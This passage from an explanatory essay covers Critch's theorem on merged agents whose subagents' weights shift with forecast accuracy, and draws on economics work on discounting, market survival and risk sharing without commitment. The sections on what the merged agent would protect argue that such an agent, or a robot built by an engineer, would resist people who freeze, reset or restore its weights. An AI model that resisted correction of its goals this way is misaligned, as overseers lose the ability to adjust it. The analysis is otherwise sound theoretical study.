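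The argument assumes that an extra spoonful becomes enormously valuable to someone who has almost none, and that the total supply has upper and lower limits. Alice and Bob can differ in their taste for risk, but they must be equally patient, because a more patient trader can make up for bad forecasts by saving more. Massari (2019) lists further exceptions to the argument.

In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley explain why the loser agrees to this. If traders have different fixed forecasts, each thinks that almost every infinite future the others believe in is impossible. So each will give up all consumption in those futures for a little more in the futures that seem possible. Only the trader with correct beliefs keeps a claim on the future that actually happens.

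When equally patient traders have logarithmic utility, their shares of total wealth change as effective weights do, just as the Kelly bettors' shares do. The price of a claim that pays out if the coin lands heads then depends on the wealth-weighted average of the traders' forecasts, which is also the forecast of the agent with mixed beliefs. Blume and Easley describe such a market as a Bayesian learner.

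### From weights to shares of a resource

With other utility functions, the division of the flour can lag well behind the weights. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, where marginal utility is consumption raised to the power −γ. A higher γ means that each extra spoonful loses value faster. At γ = 4, doubling someone's flour divides their marginal utility by 16. If Alice and Bob have the same γ, the condition for an efficient division becomes

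Alice's share / Bob's share = (Alice's weight / Bob's weight)^(1/γ)

At γ = 4, the ratio of the flour shares is the fourth root of the weight ratio. The fourth root of 61 is about 2.8, so after 50 tosses, when Bob has less than 2% of the weight, the robot still gives him 26% of the flour. The table shows his share for three values of γ. A γ of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, and a γ of 1/2 corresponds to the square-root utility used for the shared cakes.

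| Tosses | Typical weight ratio | Bob's share, γ = 1/2 | Bob's share, γ = 1 | Bob's share, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| 50 | 61 to 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 3,700 to 1 | almost nothing | 0.03% | 11% |
| 200 | 14 million to 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing | 1.6% |

At γ = 4, the flour takes 200 tosses to reach the division that it reaches in 50 under logarithmic utility. Risk aversion slows Bob's loss by a factor of γ but doesn't stop it, which is why Blume and Easley found that attitudes to risk affect how fast a trader vanishes but not whether he does. For the two learners, whose weights settle at 1 to 0.73, a γ of 4 leaves Bob with 48% of the flour permanently, so losing weight hardly reduces his share.

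Behaviour can also stay the same while the weights shift, and then change all at once. Suppose Mara's drives start with equal weights and keep making the same forecasts of the coin, with the work drive correctly forecasting 70% and the rest drive 50%. If she has the same four options every day as she had on Saturday, at first she works and then rests each day. She switches to working all day when the work drive's weight passes 0.7, which typically takes about ten tosses, so her routine doesn't change for over a week and then she stops resting altogether.

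## When the better forecaster does not win

The better forecaster wins in the long run only if the subagents are equally patient. Mara's rest drive might care mostly about today while her work drive cares about the whole year. This difference in patience shifts the weights even when the drives agree about every fact, and it can outweigh a difference in accuracy. Economists have found other conditions that let a poor forecaster survive, some of which apply to merged agents directly and others only by analogy.

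### An agent that always starts tomorrow

A discount factor is the fraction of a reward's value that remains when the reward is delayed by one step. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that spends each day on one of two objectives, work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, whose discount factor is also 0.5, so a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.25 today. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent has nothing to forecast, and it values each plan by adding up what the plan is worth to the two objectives, with equal weight on each.

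| Plan | Worth to play | Worth to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent adds up the values again every morning with equal weights, it gets the same four totals each time and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

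The agent changes its plan because it keeps resetting its weights. On the first day, it valued tomorrow's play at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it planned to work. The next morning it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays. To stick to the plan, it has to multiply play's weight by 0.5 and work's weight by 0.9, which gives 0.36 and 0.64 after rescaling. The ratio of work's weight to play's then grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, reaching 61 to 1 after a week. In the coin example, Bob's bad forecasts took 50 tosses to shift the weights that far.

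### Why fixed weights fail again

Pitis proved that the problem is general. If a method of merging has to work for objectives with different discount factors, it cannot meet all of the following conditions. Harsanyi's conditions hold (the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference), and every objective has some influence on the merged agent. The agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Its preferences also depend only on the current state of the world, not on how the world reached that state.

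The proof uses pairs of plans that differ in value for only one objective. Take two plans that are equally good for play but not for work. The merged agent's preference between them depends only on work. If both plans start a day later, the difference in their value shrinks to 90%, so the merged agent must have a discount factor of 0.9. Now take two plans that are equally good for work but not for play. By the same reasoning, the merged agent's discount factor must be 0.5, which contradicts the first result.

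Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. At every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. It only has to remember one extra number per objective. This does not determine the merged agent's own discount factor, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change its choices.

This doesn't conflict with Critch's theorem, in which each party's utility function covers the robot's whole history and so already includes any discounting. The extra factor appears only when we restate each party's utility as its value from today onwards. From here on, the effective weights include this factor. If everyone is equally patient, it cancels in the rescaling.

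### Groups that disagree about waiting

Economists had already noticed that groups whose members have different discount factors can make inconsistent choices over time. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example in which Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with 0.8, always make joint decisions by adding their utilities. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Taking the 10 today scores 20 and waiting scores 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards were a day further off, the scores would be 13 and 13.35, so they would plan to wait, then change their minds when the day came.

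Jackson and Yariv proved that any efficient way of combining different discount factors must either follow one person's preferences alone or be inconsistent over time. In their experiments, three quarters of the people who made choices for a group with mixed discount factors were biased towards immediate rewards, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that the same thing may happen inside one person, so that someone who keeps putting off work may have several motives that are each consistent over time.

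Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that the proof assumes the group judges the future the same way on every date. If that assumption is dropped, a group can be efficient and consistent without a dictator. On the second day, Constantine and Patience should have weights of 0.5 and 0.8, so that they compare 13 with 13.35 again and wait as planned. Millner and Heal proved that a group that adds up its members' utilities is consistent over time only if its weights change in this way. The weights can stay fixed only if all the members have the same discount factor.

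They also pointed out two equivalent ways to describe such a group. Either the weights shift and apply to each person's utility from today onwards, or the weights never change and apply to each person's lifetime utility, discounted back to the day of the agreement.

In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005), Gollier and Zeckhauser studied a group that shares a fixed income efficiently. The impatient members take more income early and give up some of their later income in return. Decisions about the distant future therefore mostly affect the patient members, and the group as a whole becomes more patient over time. In one example, one member discounts utility at 20% a year and the other at 5%, and the initial weights favour the impatient member by 4 to 1. Both tolerate large swings in income. The group's discount rate starts close to 20% and falls steeply after about nine years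 to nearly 5%, even though neither member has learned anything or changed their mind.

### Letting later days have a say

Pitis had reservations about this solution because it lets the agent's preferences on the first day determine its choices on every later day. That seems wrong if the agent's objectives change or if it serves several generations of people. Pitis proposed two compromises.

The simpler one is N-step commitment, in which the agent resets its weights every N steps. In the work and play example, it plays once every N days. This gives up very little of the value of the first day's plan. Whatever the agent does afterwards, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, more than the 3.00 from working every day.

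The other compromise is historical discounting. At each step, the agent updates its old weights for patience and then mixes in a small amount of the initial weights. Suppose it keeps 95% of the old weights and we hold work's weight at 1. The agent works whenever play's weight is below 0.6. After one day, play's weight falls from 1 to about 0.58, so the agent plays once and then works forever, as under full commitment. But play's weight settles at about 0.11 instead of falling to zero. If a chance later arose for play ten times as good as a day's work, the agent could still take it.

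Pitis also tried an example in which the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play. With full commitment, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the standards of the first day. If it keeps 98% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.198 by the same standards, so letting later preferences count lowers the value by only 0.002. If it resets its weights completely every day, it plays for the first five days in a row, and the value falls to 2.635.

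### Patience against accuracy

When subagents differ in both patience and accuracy, each observation multiplies a subagent's weight by its discount factor and by the probability it gave to that observation. Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms (2016), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk*, derive this rule for traders. For fixed forecasts of independent events, we can give each subagent a score:

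score = log(discount factor) − Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth

The subagent with the highest score ends up with all the weight. Both terms of the score are in nats per step, so we can compare a loss from impatience with a loss from bad forecasts. The same rule applies to merged agents.

Suppose Alice correctly says that the coin has a 70% chance of heads, while Bob always says 50%. Bob's log score will be lower than Alice's by 0.082 nats per toss on average.

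| Subagent | Log of discount factor | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, discount factor 0.90 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Bob, discount factor 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.082 | −0.092 |
| Bob, discount factor 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.082 | −0.134 |

Bob outlasts Alice if his discount factor is above about 0.977, so he does at 0.99 but not at 0.95. Alice loses to the more patient Bob because she gives up most of her claim on later rewards for a little more now. She values a reward 50 days from now at only half a percent of the same reward today.

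Bob's advantage is only 0.013 nats per toss, and a single toss moves the log of the weight ratio by far more than that. After 1,000 tosses, Alice still has about a 14% chance of being ahead.

A difference in patience also prevents a permanent split between learners. The weights of the learners with uniform and Beta(10,10) priors settled at a ratio of 1 to 0.73 because their forecasts converged. If the learner with the smaller share has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other has one of 0.98, the ratio keeps moving towards the more patient learner by a factor of about 2.8 every 100 tosses, even after both know the coin's bias.

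The general theory is harder when traders who learn also differ in patience. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper stated a condition under which such a trader must lose all his wealth, but Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*

### When the supply keeps growing

Attitudes to risk didn't affect who survived when Alice and Bob shared a fixed supply of flour, but they do if the supply grows without limit. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) found that investors' survival in a growing economy depends on a combination of accuracy, patience and risk aversion.

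For example, suppose Alice and Bob are equally patient and the flour supply grows by 2% a day. Alice makes perfect forecasts but is very risk-averse, with a γ of 6. Bob always says 50% and has a γ of 1. If each kept the same share of the flour, an extra spoonful would lose about 12% of its value to Alice every day, but only 2% of its value to Bob. An efficient robot therefore shifts flour towards Bob.

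We can include the effect of growth in the score by subtracting γ times the growth rate. This lowers Alice's score by 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 nats a day. It lowers Bob's by 0.02, and his forecasts lower it by another 0.082, for a total of 0.102. Bob's total reduction is smaller, so his share of the flour tends to 100%. If Alice's γ were 4, her reduction would be 0.08 and she would win instead. In a shrinking economy, the more risk-averse party would have the advantage.

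With a γ of 6, Alice still gets nearly all the effective weight, since she is the better forecaster and is just as patient as Bob. Her flour also keeps growing, by about 1.7% a day, but the total grows faster, so her share tends to zero. This result applies to any merged agent that efficiently divides a growing resource among subagents with utilities of this form, such as a company that divides a growing budget among its departments. It doesn't apply to Mara's drives, because her Saturdays don't get longer.

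If all the investors have the same preferences, the most accurate one eventually wins under Yan's rule, but it can take a very long time. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* has an example in which one investor knows the economy's average growth rate and the other overestimates it by a tenth of a standard deviation. If they start with equal weights, the investor who is wrong has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 periods, 13% after 500 and about 1% after 2,000.

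In a growing economy, the better forecaster may not win even if everyone has the same preferences. If people's risk aversion varies enough between low and high consumption, that variation can outweigh the difference in their beliefs. Borovička (2011) explains in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* that Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield showed this can't happen if relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits.

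### When utility doesn't add up over time

So far, each party's utility has been a sum of separate amounts for each day. In the standard version of this model, someone with a high γ dislikes both risk and large differences in consumption from one year to the next. Economists often use Epstein-Zin preferences to separate these two attitudes. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to move consumption over time, equals 1/γ in the standard model but can take any positive value under Epstein-Zin preferences.

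Borovička found that once the two are separate, an investor with worse beliefs can survive or even take over. Suppose one investor is too optimistic about economic growth. Three things affect how fast that investor's wealth grows:

- Risky assets pay more on average, because most people dislike risk, and the optimist holds more of them.
- A larger risky position makes wealth swing more, which slows its growth. Someone who loses half their money and then gains 50% has only 75% of it left.
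- The optimist expects high returns, and saves more because of them if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, or less if it is below 1.

In the standard model, these effects combine so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters, but under Epstein-Zin preferences they can combine in other ways. In an example from QuantEcon, the optimist overestimates growth by a quarter of a standard deviation, the other investor estimates it correctly, and both have an elasticity of substitution of about 1.5. The result depends on how risk-averse they both are.

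| Relative risk aversion | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either investor may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate investor takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

Both can survive because each does well when the other has nearly all the wealth. If the accurate investor dominates the market, risky assets are cheap and the optimist profits from holding a lot of them. If the optimist dominates, risky assets are so expensive that the accurate investor gains by avoiding them or betting against them. QuantEcon shows that both can survive only if risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity of substitution. People with such preferences want to learn their future early, even if they can't act on it.

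Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, offers another explanation based on each investor's effective beliefs, the beliefs that a person with logarithmic utility would need to make the same choices. A very cautious investor with correct beliefs buys a lot of insurance against bad outcomes, much as a less cautious pessimist would. An equally cautious investor who is slightly too optimistic buys less. The caution and optimism may roughly cancel, giving the optimist more accurate effective beliefs, and the optimist can then drive out the investor with correct beliefs. If the optimism is too strong, both survive.

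These effects can be large. Pohl and colleagues simulated two investors who disagree about how long booms and slumps last. One investor is right, and the other, a sceptic, slightly underestimates how long they last. The sceptic starts with 1% of total consumption and typically has 28% after 100 years, 64% after 200 and 93% after 500. The sceptic gains because the investor who is right fears long slumps and pays the sceptic a high price to insure against them.

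Critch's theorem doesn't cover subagents like these. It assumes that each party ranks gambles over whole histories by expected utility, and a party that cares about when it learns the outcome doesn't do that. Borovička's results describe efficient divisions, so they would apply to a merged agent that divided a randomly growing resource between two subagents with Epstein-Zin preferences. They are only an analogy for Mara's drives. A drive that overrates its chances might gain influence if caution would otherwise have made it miss good opportunities, but no theorem shows that it will.

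### When the parties can't bet on what divides them

An accurate trader gets richer at an inaccurate one's expense only if they can bet on what they disagree about. In an incomplete market, traders can't bet on every event. Blume and Easley found that the better forecaster may not win in such a market, and that attitudes to risk can affect who survives. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved that a trader can survive despite being both less accurate and less patient than everyone else.

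This simple case follows the construction in their proof. Alice and Bob each bake one loaf on a bad day and two loaves on a good day. Each day is equally likely to be good or bad, and it is the same for both of them. They can trade bread today for a promise of bread tomorrow, but they can't make the promise depend on whether tomorrow is good or bad. Both have logarithmic utility, so an extra loaf is worth 1 on a bad day and 0.5 on a good day.

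Alice knows the odds, so she expects an extra loaf tomorrow to be worth 0.75. Her discount factor is 0.96, which makes it worth 0.72 today. Bob thinks bad days are 60% likely, so he expects the loaf to be worth 0.8. His discount factor is 0.90, which also makes it worth 0.72 today. Bob's impatience makes him want to borrow, but his pessimism cancels this by making him want to save. Neither has any reason to trade, so they each eat their own bread every day.

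If they could bet on the weather, Bob would bet on bad days. His score would be about −0.126, compared with −0.041 for Alice, and he would eventually lose everything. Coury and Sciubba also cite work by Beker and Chattopadhyay, who found incomplete markets in which the traders with correct beliefs don't survive.

A merged agent faces a similar limit when it can't observe the fact in dispute, as with the walnuts in the cake, or when its subagents forbid it to act on what it observes. If Alice and Bob ban their robot from using the tint of the cake, neither can win the whole cake by predicting the tint. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) considers whether such limits might be a good idea. But the theorems about incomplete markets concern traders who each own their income and trade at market prices. The subagents in a merger have pooled what they control under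 a single policy, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy. If the merger is efficient among all possible policies, it already includes the bets that are missing from an incomplete market.

### When new parties keep arriving

Selection also takes time, and the parties may not last long enough. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) modelled a market in which people die and newcomers replace them. Everyone tries to predict a public signal that is either good or bad. The true chance of a good signal is the average of everyone's forecasts, so the probability they are trying to learn depends on what they believe.

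If people live forever in this model, they learn from the same signals and almost all their disagreement disappears within about 75 rounds. The figure they agree on differs each time Bouchaud and Farmer run the model. If people die, newcomers start with random opinions and ignore everything that happened before they arrived, so disagreement never ends. Bold bets that happen to succeed make some people very rich, so accuracy doesn't reliably lead to wealth. Market prices reflect the opinions of the rich more than the average opinion, which in this model is the truth.

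Suppose that, in the coin example, someone new takes Bob's place every ten tosses, also always says 50%, and gets half the weight on arrival. Alice's lead typically reaches only 2.3 to 1 before the next replacement makes the weights equal again. She remains the better forecaster throughout, but she loses the weight she has gained each time a new person arrives.

Among subagents, the newcomer might be a new department in a company or an ambition that Mara develops in middle age. This is another analogy, because Critch's theorem has a fixed list of parties who all sign the agreement at the start. It doesn't determine how much weight a newcomer should get or who should give it up. The existing subagents would have to negotiate that with the newcomer, each starting from whatever weight it had left.

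## Whether the shift breaks the bargain or carries it out

After a few years, a subagent that has lost most of its weight may feel cheated, even though the merged agent has done exactly what everyone agreed to. Its complaint matters mostly if it can leave.

### The case that nothing has decayed

When Alice and Bob merge, they agree on a policy and a pair of initial weights, which then stay fixed. The robot uses the effective weights to work out what the policy requires next, so it is carrying out the deal when it shifts them. Similarly, a tenant whose rent follows a price index pays a different amount each year under the same lease.

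The rest of the policy also stays efficient, whatever the robot observes. Suppose that after history h, some other way of continuing would be better for both Alice and Bob, each judging by beliefs updated on h. Weight Alice's gain by w₁P₁(o | a) and Bob's by w₂P₂(o | a). Neither weight is negative, so if at least one is positive, the weighted sum of the gains is positive. But by Critch's recursion, the robot already chooses this action and every later one to maximize that weighted sum. So Alice and Bob can't find an amendment that both would strictly prefer.

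There is also a proof that doesn't use weights. Alice and Bob could have written the amendment into the original policy as an instruction for what to do after h. If both thought h was possible under the policy, including it would have made both expect more from the deal when they signed it, so the original policy wouldn't have been Pareto optimal.

The proof rules out new bets as well as new ways of dividing cake, but it assumes that Alice and Bob update only on what the robot observes. If Bob learns privately that the bakery the robot uses for his cakes has closed, he and Alice might both gain if he tells the robot and they share the savings.

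### Why the merged agent would resist a freeze or a reset

Suppose the robot has two cakes to divide, one after the other, and each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities for the two cakes. Alice gives each cake a 90% chance of looking red, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of looking green, whatever the other cake looks like. They start with equal weights. The first cake is red, so the effective weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake.

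If the second cake is red too, Alice's weight rises further and she gets that cake as well. If it is green, the weights become equal again and the robot splits the cake. The table compares this policy with two changes someone might make after the first cake. The robot's score is 0.9 times what Alice expects plus 0.1 times what Bob expects.

| Weights after the first cake | Second cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Robot's score |
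|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shifting, as agreed | Alice if red, split if green | 29 | 18 | 27.9 |
| Freeze at 0.9 and 0.1 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Reset to equal, then shift again | Alice if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The robot loses 0.9 from either change, so it has a reason to resist both. Alice would like only the freeze and Bob only the reset. Before the first cake, they would both have rejected either change, because each expected 27.9 from the second cake under the agreed policy and 27 under either change.

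The robot scores policies using today's weights, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that will change those weights tomorrow still scores highest. As with the single cake, the weights apply to what each person expects before the robot looks.

The imaginary coin in Critch's proof leads to the same conclusion, because the merged agent changes only its beliefs about the coin, never its utility function. Freezing the weights would make the agent ignore future evidence about the coin, and resetting them would make it forget past evidence. An agent that expects to use evidence well has no reason to want either change.

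### The case that the compromise has changed

Bob might reply that he wouldn't sign this deal today. If he and Alice bargained again after the first cake and still agreed on equal weights, he would expect 27 from the second cake instead of 18. In an interview with Filan, Critch described a similar regret, using the interview itself as a hypothetical example. A guest agrees to a recording because he wrongly thinks the software is safe, then finds that it has violated his privacy and his neighbour's. He might have refused if he had known better.

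The goal that the merged agent visibly pursues has also changed. Desai and colleagues' agent headed for one goal on the frozen lake and then turned towards the other. An agent that stopped wanting the first goal at that moment would have taken the same route. Watching more crossings would rule out some explanations, such as wants that change on a timer. But an agent whose wants changed in just the right way in response to successful moves and slips would take the same route as the merged agent every time.

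An observer could learn more by offering the agent a way to prevent the change. Marian had a reason to press the button that preserved her wish to paint the wall, because she would otherwise lose that wish overnight. An agent that cared only about the first goal would have a similar reason to prevent the change. The merged agent would give something up to keep its weights able to shift.

Bob can regret the deal even if it is being carried out as agreed. Someone who buys fire insurance and has no fire wouldn't pay for the same year again, but the insurer has kept its side of the bargain. However, the policyholder has already paid, while Bob may still be contributing money, work or information to the robot. If he can withdraw them, his regret matters because he may do so.

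### Whether the loser has a reason to defect

Critch told Filan that Pareto optimality is useful mainly because it helps people cooperate. Each party has a best alternative to the agreement, and the others may not know how good it is. If a plan wastes something that could have gone to one party, the plan may be needlessly worse for that party than its alternative. But this argument applies when the agreement is signed. Later, a Pareto-optimal plan can still be worse for Bob than leaving.

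Ngo's objection to merging by weighted sums applies here, since a party that learns it will get no more cake has a strong incentive to break the deal. He expected realistic parties to keep some power for themselves even when this is wasteful, as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition. Some mergers may leave nobody able to defect. For example, two AI systems could build a third together while monitoring each other, hand over everything they own to it and shut down. A department that joins a company-wide plan, by contrast, usually keeps its staff and can still slow its work.

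One reply to Ngo is that a party that has lost weight still expects to regain it if it trusts its own beliefs, because each party expects its own weight to rise. One of the losing parties on the frozen lake stayed hopeful until the agent turned. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot divides many cakes, and the first four are red. Alice's weight is now 6,561 times Bob's. But Bob still thinks nine cakes in ten will be green, so he expects the weights to be level again after about five more cakes.

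This reply works only if Bob still trusts his forecast and enough cakes remain. He would have to be very stubborn to trust it after four red cakes in a row, which he had given a chance of 1 in 10,000. If only three cakes remain, even three green ones would leave Alice ahead by nine to one, and the robot would give her all three.

If Bob learns from what he sees, he may come to agree with Alice's forecasts and realise that his weight won't recover. But learners often keep some weight permanently, so he may still prefer to stay. The reply also fails when the loss has nothing to do with forecasts. If Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide whose utility the robot will maximise, the loser knows at once that their own utility will get no weight. An impatient subagent can likewise foresee that its weight will keep falling.

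### Arrangements that nobody can enforce

Economists have studied a similar problem among people who share risk without a court to enforce their promises. In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993), two people receive random incomes and can help each other, but whoever has more today can always keep it. If either breaks the arrangement, both live on their own incomes from then on. An arrangement is sustainable if each person does at least as well by staying as by leaving every day, whatever has happened before.

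In one of Kocherlakota's examples, a fair coin decides each day whether Alice or Bob receives a sack of flour. Each person's utility is the square root of their share of the sack, and each has a discount factor of 0.5. If they always split the sack equally, each gets a total discounted utility of about 1.41. Whoever has today's sack could instead keep it, which gives them 1 today plus an expected 0.5 from future days without sharing. Since 1.5 is more than 1.41, equal sharing breaks down.

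Alice and Bob can still share, but less. If whoever gets the sack keeps 64% of it and hands over the rest, staying is worth 0.8 today and 0.7 for the future, which equals the 1.5 from leaving. The corresponding weights are about 0.57 for the person with the sack and 0.43 for the other. These weights change whenever the sack goes to the other person, whereas Critch's rule would never change them, because Alice and Bob agree about every probability.

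*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general rule. Each situation has a range of weight ratios at which both people would stay. Yesterday's ratio carries over if it is in today's range, and otherwise moves to the nearest end of the range, where one person is indifferent between staying and leaving. The person who might leave therefore gets the smallest increase in weight that keeps them in an efficient arrangement.

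Ligon and colleagues tested the model on consumption data from three Indian villages. It explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, which a model of full risk sharing couldn't. It did less well on average consumption, because richer households consumed less than it predicted. This is good evidence that people who can't enforce promises adjust their shares roughly as the model describes, although the households weren't subagents of a single agent.

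They also compared this rule with one that returns the ratio to its starting value whenever possible, so that past transfers don't matter. That resembles resetting the merged agent's weights, and it is also wasteful. A household has less reason to help today if helping can't earn it a larger claim on the future, so the village shares less risk.

A threat to stop sharing forever may seem hard to believe, since both people would soon want to start again. Ligon and colleagues point out that a new efficient arrangement can replace the threat, giving the person who broke the old one as little as possible. The other person then has the best deal available, so they have no reason to renegotiate.

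Sharing is easier to sustain when people are patient. In the flour example, equal sharing becomes sustainable when the discount factor is above about 0.59. Kocherlakota (1996) proved in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that if some form of full risk sharing is sustainable, as it is when people are patient enough, every efficient arrangement eventually settles into one. Otherwise the shares fluctuate forever.

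### When the weights move against the better forecaster

*Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) models two parties who disagree about the future and can't enforce promises. The weights first move according to how well each party predicted the latest event, as in Critch's theorem. If this leaves one party with too little weight to want to stay, its weight rises to the minimum at which it will stay.

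Suppose that in the two-cake example Bob has one chance to leave, after the first cake, and that his leaving would give him and Alice 20 each. Under the original policy he expects only 18 from the second cake, so he would leave. The smallest concession that would keep him is a promise that if the second cake is green, he will get all of it with probability 2/9 and half of it with probability 7/9. He then expects exactly 20. Alice expects about 28.6, which is less than the 29 she expected before but well above the 20 she would get if he left.

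This promise corresponds to raising Bob's effective weight after the red cake from 0.10 to about 0.18. Alice wouldn't welcome the change if Bob had to stay, because it leaves her worse off. She accepts it because Bob can leave, which makes the original policy unavailable. If they foresee this when they sign, and make the same promise to Alice in case the first cake is green, the ability to leave only slightly lowers what each expects from the second cake in this example, from 27.9 to 27.7.

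The minimum weight can also rise when a party's alternative improves. If Bob gets a good outside offer on the day the robot observes something Alice predicted better, his weight may go up even though his forecast was worse.

Beker and Espino applied their model to a market in which one trader has correct beliefs and the other is always too pessimistic about how long economic expansions last. With perfect enforcement, the pessimist would eventually lose everything, but when traders can leave, both always keep some consumption and the weights never settle. Beker and Espino also compared four versions of the model in simulations based on US data. Only the version with both different beliefs and limited enforcement reproduced the size of certain patterns in stock returns. This supports the combination only indirectly, because stock returns depend on many other things.

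### What an agent would protect

If the merger is binding, a merged agent that protects its goal should protect the whole policy. When Mara wakes up tired on her second Saturday, she should therefore rest, even though the work drive had more weight the week before. The agent would resist anyone who tried to freeze its weights, and would also have a reason to stop a losing subagent from taking back its contribution.

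If the subagents can leave, the policy has to include the minimum weights that keep them in, and the agent may do better by giving a losing subagent more weight than by letting it leave. The agent also has to remember its promises. Plans of this kind don't satisfy the usual Bellman equation, because a planner who started afresh each day would ignore earlier promises (Marcet and Marimon, 2019, *Recursive Contracts*). Marcet and Marimon solve this by adding a variable that records past commitments and acts as the weights for the rest of the plan. An agent that lost this record would break its promises even if it still knew every subagent's utility function and initial weight.

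An engineer could also build an agent that preserves its goal but breaks the agreement with Bob. Suppose that after the first red cake, the engineer copies the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 into a new utility function and gives the robot a single forecast of its own. The new robot would give Alice the second cake whatever its colour, and it would resist anyone who tried to restore the original policy.

The subagents may also have goals to protect. After the first cake, Alice gains if the weights freeze and Bob gains if they reset, so either might try to change the robot if they still control part of it. A robot that defends the agreed policy would have to resist both of them, but as long as Alice and Bob update only on what the robot observes, it would never block a change they both wanted.

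## Objections to rewarding good forecasters, and mergers that hold the weights fixed

Critch doesn't recommend the theorem's rule. He told Filan that the most likely way for the work to do harm, though still unlikely, was for somebody to copy the formula and run it. Everyone would be excited to sign because the deal would look great by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would then lose badly.

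Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. People who expect to win their bets are more willing to cooperate, but the policy then rewards whoever had the more accurate beliefs at the time of the merger. Critch didn't know how to balance the two, and said that even Harsanyi's approach needs fairness as an added constraint.

Filan objected that stock markets also reward people who know more, and that they seem stable. Critch replied that some people have revolted against them, as in the Occupy Wall Street protests, and that a small minority could get so good at prediction that it controls most resources. Filan then pointed out that someone who knows little about companies can buy an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole market.

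A subagent can do something similar by adopting the weighted average of all the subagents' forecasts as its own. Its weight then never changes, because a subagent gains weight only when it gave a result a higher probability than that average did. But the merged agent then no longer acts on the subagent's own opinions.

Pitis raised a different problem, which arises when the merged agent knows more than the parties. Suppose the robot has records of thousands of cakes and knows that half of them are red. The bet on the tint is then worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, while splitting the cake is worth 20 to each. If the robot keeps to the agreed policy, it knowingly gives both of them less than it could. The bet is worse for both whenever the true chance of red is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the true chance is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, so compared with splitting the cake, she gains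 7 and he loses 17. Pitis concluded that the parties should try to agree on the probabilities.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob's support for the bet is a spurious agreement, because it depends on beliefs that can't both be right. Mongin argued that such agreement gives nobody else a reason to endorse the plan. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they think it will end their old way of life, which they would welcome. The others want it because they love the old way of life and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient.

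Mongin thought the organisation shouldn't base its case for the bridge on this unanimity. It can rely only on the citizens' preferences and their reasons for them, and those reasons conflict. The reasons don't justify refusing the bridge either.

People can also agree on a decision procedure for incompatible reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters choosing a rule for passing an amendment. Those in favour believe more than two-thirds of voters agree with them, and those against believe the same about their own side. Both groups therefore support a two-thirds rule. A merger is also a choice of procedure, and each party may support the merger because it expects the procedure to favour its own side.

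The objection gets stronger with more parties. Blume and colleagues imagine a proposal that will benefit one of many equal groups and harm the others, where each group is certain that it will be the one to benefit. With a hundred groups, everyone votes for a plan that they all know will harm 99% of them.

### A test for bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test based on this objection. A plan passes if everyone it affects prefers it to the alternative given their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under some single set of probabilities, even one that none of them believes.

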